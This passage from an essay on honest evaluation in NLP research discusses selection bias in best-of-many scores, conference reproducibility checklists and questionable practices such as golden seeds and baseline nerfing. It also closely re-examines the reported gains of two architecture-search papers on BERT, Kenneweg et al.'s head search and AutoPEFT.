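In other simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave every candidate the same true quality and scored them all on the same 500 items. The uncorrected best score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with fifty, while SIREN was never off by more than 0.4. When one system had fifty candidates and an identical system had three, the uncorrected best score favoured the first 94% of the time. An ordinary 95% interval around the best of fifty contained the true score in only about half of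 the trials.

Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven language models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. Each run used 100 questions and either random search or DSPy, a program that writes and tests prompts automatically. They then evaluated a shortlist of ten or six candidates from each run on 1,251 other maths questions or 1,101 other law questions. Eleven models, two subjects, two methods and four search budgets made 176 comparisons between a tuned system and its default prompt.

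| | Best score on the shortlist | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Average error against SIREN's own target | 1.85 points | 0.24 |
| Correct about whether tuning helped, by SIREN's target | 109 of 176 | 167 of 176 |
| Average error against each method's own target | 0.22 points | 0.24 |
| Correct about whether tuning helped, by its own target | 165 of 176 | 165 of 176 |

The first two rows favor SIREN largely because they measure both methods against the quantity SIREN estimates, which is the performance of a weighted mixture of the shortlist. With the weighting that Zhang and colleagues used, a candidate five points better than another gets only about 5% more weight, so the mixture performs much like an average member of the shortlist. The best candidate scores above that average, and this difference accounts for most of the 1.85 points. The last two rows, from an analysis in their appendix, compare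 each method's estimate with the performance of the candidate or mixture it describes, and by that measure the two methods are equally accurate.

This makes sense because the search never used the 1,251 or 1,101 questions, and the only selection on them was among ten candidates or fewer. Picking the best of so few on so many questions added only 0.22 points. The same choice on RTE's 277 pairs would add more, so a correction would be worthwhile there. A fine-tuning team that plans to deploy its top head should use a sharper weighting than Zhang and colleagues did, so that the estimate more closely describes that head, and accept somewhat less reliable intervals when two heads are nearly tied.

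SIREN's guarantee covers the frozen shortlist but not the search that produced it. Searching again with other examples or another seed would leave a different shortlist, and the interval doesn't include that variation. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by rerunning one small search ten times on the law questions. The original run's SIREN estimate was 34.96%, and the prompts from the ten searches averaged 35.20% on separate questions. But the interval for the gap between the frozen mixture and the rerun searches ran from −3.0 to 1.9 points, which is too wide to show that the two are equivalent. A team making a claim about its search procedure still needs nested cross-validation.

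SIREN also can't correct for a dev set that already influenced the choice of candidates. If the team designed its extra wide heads after seeing dev scores, every split of those 277 pairs contains the chance variation that prompted the designs. The team can still run SIREN on the same 277 pairs if it wrote down all its heads in advance, trained them for a fixed number of epochs and used the dev pairs only to pick a winner at the end, because the pairs then had no influence on the list. This also requires keeping every head on the list, not only the ten with the best dev scores.

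### What conferences ask for

The main conferences now ask for much of this information. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the leading conferences on language processing, has authors fill in a checklist with each submission. They explain how they selected models, report the results of hyperparameter searches "even if they were stopped early", and name the dataset they tuned on, which should not normally be the evaluation set. They also state whether a result is a single run, a maximum or an average, and give the model's validation score next to its test score. Finally, they report the sizes of all data splits and the compute for every experiment, including those left out of the paper.

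These answers have been public since 2025. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that the conference would print each accepted paper's checklist as an appendix and that later ACL conferences would do the same. Organisers can reject a paper without a full review (desk rejection) if its answers are misleading.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also rejects papers submitted without its checklist. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper on email agents, reproduces the checklist's instructions. Authors may answer "No" to a question if they justify it, for example by explaining that error bars would take too much compute. NeurIPS encourages reviewers to consult the answers.

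ACL Rolling Review doesn't ask about two items on the disclosure list, how hard authors tuned their baselines and how many times they scored models on the reporting set. NAACL was stricter in one respect in the earlier *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 conference, where it asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the bounds of every hyperparameter. A team can answer those older questions too and add the baseline's tuning budget. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends that authors state their tuning procedure and apply it to the baselines as well.

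Checklists depend on authors telling the truth. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* points out that somebody who invented their results could fill one in just as easily. In 2024, NeurIPS tried an automatic assistant that compared authors' answers with the text of their papers, but it could only check that a paper mentioned error bars, not that they came from real runs. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a stronger check, in which authors list how to reproduce each figure and table, and an AI agent runs their code and flags numbers that don't match. This would catch an invented 80.1% but not one that came from a lucky run, because the best run of ten can be reproduced from its saved checkpoint, and the code for the final configuration doesn't show that 91 others were tried.

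### Names for these faults

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez et al., 2024) lists 44 ways a reported result can mislead without being outright fraud. Most fall into three groups: contamination, where information from the test set influences the model; cherrypicking, where researchers choose runs or settings that make their own method look better; and misreporting, which covers errors and omissions in the write-up.

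Leech and colleagues class tuning on the test set as contamination and call it "over-hyping" (after "hyperparameter"). The search in the first version of the invented result avoids this, but that version has faults from their other two families, cherrypicking and misreporting. The cherrypicking faults are picking the best of ten seeds (a "golden seed") and under-tuning the standard head ("baseline nerfing"). The misreporting faults are giving the standard head's single run without an error bar (a "point score") and leaving out the three dropped designs, which resembles the "file drawer", the failure to report negative results.

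They also mark which practices could plausibly happen by accident, and they include over-hyping and baseline nerfing but not golden seeds or point scores. That seems right for a headline number, though their description of a golden seed, training or tuning with many seeds, would also cover BERT's restarts, which did not inflate its scores from the GLUE server. The catalogue gives real examples of many of the practices but doesn't estimate how common any of them is.

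Leech and colleagues consider whether misreporting is the only fault that matters, since readers could discount all the others if authors described everything they did. They think this is true in theory, but that the records of a modern training process can be too large for anyone to digest in practice. This objection is stronger for large pretrained models, whose training data are often secret, than for fine-tuning a head on RTE, where the full disclosure fits in a table of a dozen rows.

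### What honesty costs

Researchers object that all this takes too much work and that reviewers will punish them for it. Most of the work is in the experiments. In the invented example, the misleading version took 103 runs: 92 for the search, ten final runs and one baseline run. Tuning the standard head and retraining it ten times added 102 more, so an honest comparison took about twice as many runs. Disclosure takes almost no effort if the team kept a log. A team that can't do the extra runs can write that it used the standard head at its default settings and that part of the gap may come from tuning. A justified "No" of this kind is acceptable under the NeurIPS rules.

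The fear that reviewers will penalise honesty is harder to dismiss, but ACL Rolling Review promises to instruct its reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and says that a "No" on the checklist is not a ground for rejection. It adds that authors may fare worse if reviewers discover a limitation that the paper left out. NeurIPS (2026) asks its reviewers to consider whether authors are careful and honest about both the strengths and weaknesses of their work.

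These rules protect a team that admits a flaw in a paper with a good result, but they do much less for a team whose good result disappears once it tunes the baseline. NeurIPS accepts papers on negative results only if the finding is surprising and changes how people think about an important question. An experiment that merely failed to turn out as hoped doesn't qualify, so a new head that ties with the standard one would almost certainly fall short.

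So the objection is partly right, and the honest team may lose a publication to a rival who reported the best of ten seeds. Leech and colleagues trace much of the problem to this incentive, since researchers have to certify their own improvements and can rarely publish their failures. Individual honesty won't remove the incentive, but conferences could reduce it by asking everybody the same questions, including the two about baselines and repeated looks at the reporting set, and publishing the answers, so that omitting the baseline budget counts against a paper.

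## Checking two published architecture searches

Until conferences publish those answers, readers have to dig them out of the papers themselves. Five questions cover most fine-tuning papers:

1. What did the team select? Words like "best" and "early stopping" in the implementation details usually mean that somebody kept the highest of several scores.
2. On which data did they select, and on which did they report? If a paper mentions only one labelled set besides the training data, it probably served for both.
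3. Out of how many? The number that matters is how many configurations they trained, which is usually far smaller than the search space.
4. Against what baseline? Check whether the team tuned it, and whether they ran it or copied its score.
5. With how much noise? Look for the number of runs and their spread, then convert the claimed gain into a number of examples.

Short papers leave out plenty of harmless detail, so a missing answer doesn't prove a fault. The reader should write "not stated" and trust the claim a little less.

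Kenneweg, Schröder and Hammer (2024) searched for better classification heads in *Neural Architecture Search for Sentence Classification with BERT*, and Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) searched for better adapter layouts in *AUTOPEFT*. (This is a different Zhou from the one who studied random seeds.) Both are historical examples, since Kenneweg and colleagues first presented their work at a conference in 2022, both teams mainly used the smaller BERT model, and publishing GLUE dev scores was common practice at the time.

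| Question | Kenneweg and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they selected | a head for each task | an adapter layout, and the best checkpoint of each run |
| Selection data | not stated | probably the GLUE dev set |
| Reporting data | not stated | GLUE dev set; SuperGLUE evaluation set |
| Configurations tried | not stated, from 75 million possible | 200, from 5.45 million possible |
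| Baseline | the standard head at one learning rate | full fine-tuning and seven PEFT methods, in default settings |
| Noise | no seeds or spread stated | mean and standard deviation over five seeds |

### Seventy-five million heads

Kenneweg and colleagues questioned the habit of putting a single output layer on top of BERT. Their search could add up to five dense layers, convolutional layers and extra attention blocks, change how BERT's outputs are pooled into one vector, and freeze or train BERT itself. It used Bayesian optimisation with Hyperband, which stops weak candidates early. On six GLUE tasks, the heads it found averaged 84.2% accuracy, against 83.3% for the standard head.

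Most of that 0.9-point average gain comes from one task, MRPC. The six tasks gained 5.4 points in total, and MRPC accounts for 4 of them, so the other five gained an average of about 0.3 points. If the MRPC scores come from the dev set, 4 points correspond to 16 sentence pairs.

On CoLA and RTE, the search returned the standard head, so architecture can't explain any difference between the two rows of results on those tasks. Kenneweg and colleagues describe the improvement there as small. These two tasks are the paper's best built-in measure of noise, and they also suggest that the single layer is hard to beat.

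They ran the search again with only 500 training examples per task. The gains were larger, 2.9 points on average. The last column assumes that they scored the models on the dev sets. (MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another.)

| Task, 500 training examples | Standard head | Head found | Gain | Gain in dev examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.5 | 86.9 | 3.4 | 30 of 872 |
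| CoLA | 76.1 | 76.3 | 0.2 | 2 of 1,043 |
| MRPC | 73.3 | 75.2 | 1.9 | 8 of 408 |
| MNLI | 46.3 | 52.9 | 6.6 | about 650 of 9,815 |
| RTE | 56.6 | 60.6 | 4.0 | 11 of 277 |
| QQP | 73.6 | 75.1 | 1.5 | about 600 of 40,430 |

The CoLA search again returned the standard head, so its 0.2-point gain compares a head with itself. Kenneweg and colleagues still count this gain when they write that the heads they found beat the baseline in all cases. Beating the baseline every time would be unsurprising if the search scored its candidates on the same examples used to report results, because the standard head is one of the 75 million options and the best score in a thorough search will rarely fall below the baseline's.

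The RTE gain could easily be luck. Models that are right 57% to 61% of the time on a yes-or-no task are not much better than guessing, so two of them might disagree on 30% of the pairs. The noise that each model's score doesn't share with the others would then have a standard deviation of √(0.15/277), or 2.3 points, and the best of about fifteen equally good heads would score 4 points above its true accuracy.

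The MNLI dev set has nearly 10,000 examples, so the choice of examples adds only about half a point of noise, too little to explain the gap. The two trained models really did differ, but the head may not be the cause. Ten epochs on 500 examples in batches of 32 is only 160 training steps, and Mosbach and colleagues showed that BERT often fails to train with so few. The baseline scored 46% on a task with three possible answers, which suggests it was undertrained. Its learning rate, 0.00002, came from the original BERT paper, and a higher rate or longer training might have brought much of the same gain.

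Kenneweg and colleagues also don't say which examples they scored, but their 56.6% on RTE gives a clue. A single run on RTE's 277 dev pairs can't produce that score, because 156 correct answers make 56.3% and 157 make 56.7%. Cutting off the last digit instead of rounding would turn 56.68 into 56.6, but it would also make their 73.3% on MRPC impossible, because 299 of 408 is 73.28%, which would become 73.2%. The RTE figure is therefore an average over several runs or batches, or it comes from other examples. A reader can make this check whenever a paper gives three digits for a small dev set.

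For MRPC on the full training data, the best of a hundred equally good heads whose predictions differ on 10% of the pairs would score about 2.8 points too high. Selection luck could therefore account for much of the 4-point gain, and an unlucky baseline run for some of the rest. Part of the gain could also be real.

The easiest first step is to check the public code for which examples guided the search. If the search used the dev set, it never selected an architecture by its score on the training pairs, so the team can use those pairs for a fair test. They would divide MRPC's 3,668 training pairs into ten parts and train the standard head and the published head ten times each, holding out a different part each time for scoring. The twenty runs take roughly 500 steps each. The measured gap between the heads would have a standard error below one point, so a true 4-point gain would be obvious.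 If the search instead used part of the training data, it did not inflate the dev scores, and comparing the heads on the dev set with ten new seeds each would be enough.

The baseline is still untuned. If the gain holds up, the standard head should also be trained at three or four other learning rates, with the best one chosen on held-out pairs. Otherwise, it's unclear whether the convolutional layers caused the gain.

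### Two hundred adapter layouts

Zhou and colleagues' AutoPEFT chooses which of BERT's twelve layers get extra modules and how large the modules are. It combines serial adapters, which come after a layer's feed-forward block; parallel adapters, which sit beside it; and prefix vectors. Each kind of module has eleven possible sizes, including zero, so there are 2¹² × 11³ = 5,451,776 layouts.

The system first tried 100 layouts at random, then used Bayesian optimisation to choose 100 more, aiming for both high scores and few trained weights. For the main result, it trained every candidate on RTE for a single epoch to save compute. The resulting layout has modules in layers 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, and its trained weights amount to 0.76% of the model's size.

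Zhou and colleagues then trained this layout with five seeds on RTE and on seven GLUE tasks that the search had not used. They also ran a larger version, searching separately on RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA and reusing the best layouts on the other four tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Layout found on RTE | Layouts from four searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 71.12 | 72.20 | 72.35 |
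| MRPC | 85.74 | 87.16 | 87.45 |
| STS-B | 89.00 | 88.77 | 89.17 |
| CoLA | 59.32 | 60.30 | 60.92 |
| SST-2 | 92.57 | 92.22 | 92.22 |
| QNLI | 91.50 | 90.90 | 91.12 |
| QQP | 91.52 | 90.37 | 90.64 |
| MNLI | 84.43 | 83.46 | 84.01 |
| Average of all eight | 83.15 | 83.17 | 83.49 |
| Average without RTE | 84.87 | 84.74 | 85.08 |

On RTE, the layout beats full fine-tuning by 1.1 points, or three of the 277 dev pairs. Variation between seeds alone gives that gap a standard error of about 0.8 points. On the seven tasks not used in the search, the layout averages 84.74 and full fine-tuning averages 84.87.

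Choosing checkpoints by dev score may also have helped AutoPEFT's layout on RTE. Zhou and colleagues say they reported the best GLUE dev score, following earlier work, and they did so for every method. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment on half of RTE's dev set, choosing checkpoints this way raised adapters' score 1.5 points more than full fine-tuning's. On the whole dev set the difference would be about 1.1 points, as large as AutoPEFT's lead. Chen and colleagues' figure for adapters was uncertain, so this is only a plausible explanation of the lead.

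It is less clear which examples guided the search for layouts. In their formula for the search, Zhou and colleagues give dev-set accuracy as an example of the score to maximise, but they don't name the split in their appendix on the search settings or in the instructions published with the code. For SuperGLUE, they write that they set aside a tenth of the training data as the *new* validation set, which suggests that they had not done so for GLUE. Most likely, the same 277 RTE pairs guided the search and produced the published score.

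Retraining with five seeds doesn't remove the advantage of a layout that happens to suit the RTE pairs used in the search, so the other seven tasks are a useful check. The RTE layout beat full fine-tuning by 1.4 points on MRPC and 1.0 on CoLA. Because the search used RTE's pairs, its lead on MRPC can't come from a chance fit to MRPC's pairs. The layout was behind on the other five tasks. This matches Chen and colleagues' finding that adapters do relatively well on small tasks.

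In the larger version, the layouts beat full fine-tuning by 1.2 points on average on the four tasks with their own searches, and trailed it by 0.5 on the four with borrowed layouts. Task size explains part of this, because the searches ran on the four smallest tasks. On MRPC, STS-B and CoLA, layouts searched on the task itself beat the RTE layout by 0.4 points on average. That gain could reflect real adaptation to the task or luck on its dev set.

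### What AutoPEFT did well

Zhou and colleagues answered more of the five questions than most. They stated their search budget, published the exact layout, reran every baseline in their main table, and reported means and standard deviations.

The standard deviations show that some baselines' averages depend on single failures. MAM adapters, one of the seven PEFT methods, average 47.9 on CoLA with a standard deviation of 24.0. Four runs near 60 and one at zero would give these figures. Their SST-2 score fits the same pattern, as does the MNLI score of parallel adapters. Without its two failed runs, MAM's GLUE average would be about 82.8 instead of 80.25, much closer to AutoPEFT's 83.17. Users care about failures, but one failure in five runs gives only a rough idea of how often they happen.

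AutoPEFT's lead over other PEFT methods is also smaller outside RTE. On the seven other tasks, the RTE layout averages 84.74 and AdaMix averages 84.73. AdaMix mixes several adapters and trains 0.81% as many weights as the full model. All the baselines in this table used their default sizes, while AutoPEFT had tried 200 layouts. Zhou and colleagues varied the size of several baselines in a separate comparison on four tasks, though with one seed per point.

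They also compared their guided search with a random search of 200 layouts, starting both from the same 100 layouts. At similar accuracy, the guided search found layouts with far fewer trained weights. This single comparison, on RTE, supports a claim about size more than one about accuracy.

The RoBERTa-large results are weaker evidence than the BERT table because the paper copied the scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA from earlier papers and gave no spread. The layouts from separate searches averaged 89.1 on six tasks, compared with 88.2 for full fine-tuning.

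Their best evidence is on SuperGLUE. They took the layout found on RTE, trained it on four new tasks, chose checkpoints on a held-out tenth of the training data and reported results on the official evaluation sets, so neither the layout nor the choice of checkpoints depended on the examples they reported on. The layout averaged 66.8, compared with 66.0 for full fine-tuning, 65.2 for LoRA and 64.9 for serial adapters, and it beat LoRA and serial adapters on all four tasks.

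The lead over full fine-tuning comes from COPA, which has 100 evaluation questions with two possible answers each. Full fine-tuning got 51.8% on COPA, barely better than guessing. On the other three tasks, full fine-tuning averaged 70.7 and the layout 70.3. Across both benchmarks, AutoPEFT roughly matches full fine-tuning while training under 1% as many weights, which is a useful result even without the three RTE pairs.

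A team can settle the doubt about RTE without repeating the search. It can train the published layout and the full model with ten seeds each (twenty short runs), choose checkpoints on 249 held-out training pairs, and upload the predictions to the GLUE server, if the server still returns scores. With 3,000 test pairs, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, small enough to detect a loss or gain of two points or more. Confirming a one-point lead would take many more seeds, but the important claim doesn't depend on it.

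### A search that kept its data separate

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a comparable search with clean splits in *Sparse Structure Search for Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, so the extra care was practical at the time. They cited Chen and colleagues' warning and made their own training, validation and test sets from the labelled data. They fitted the added modules on one part of the training data and used another part to adjust which modules to keep. They then retrained the final layout from fresh weights, and repeated the experiment four times with different seeds. The search took five to eight times as long as ordinary training.

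Hu and colleagues' layout for T5-large, a model with 703 million weights, trained only about 0.014% of them and averaged 87.2 on seven GLUE tasks. Full fine-tuning averaged 87.9, so the search didn't beat it, and they presented the result as keeping 99% of full fine-tuning's performance. They also reported their SuperGLUE average with and without COPA, because COPA scores varied so much that they dominated the average.

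Using separate data did not make the comparison precise. BitFit trained about six times as many weights as the layout and averaged 86.9. The layout's lead over BitFit comes entirely from CoLA, where it was 2.4 points ahead, with standard deviations of 4.8 for the layout and 3.9 for BitFit. On the other six tasks, BitFit was ahead by less than a tenth of a point.
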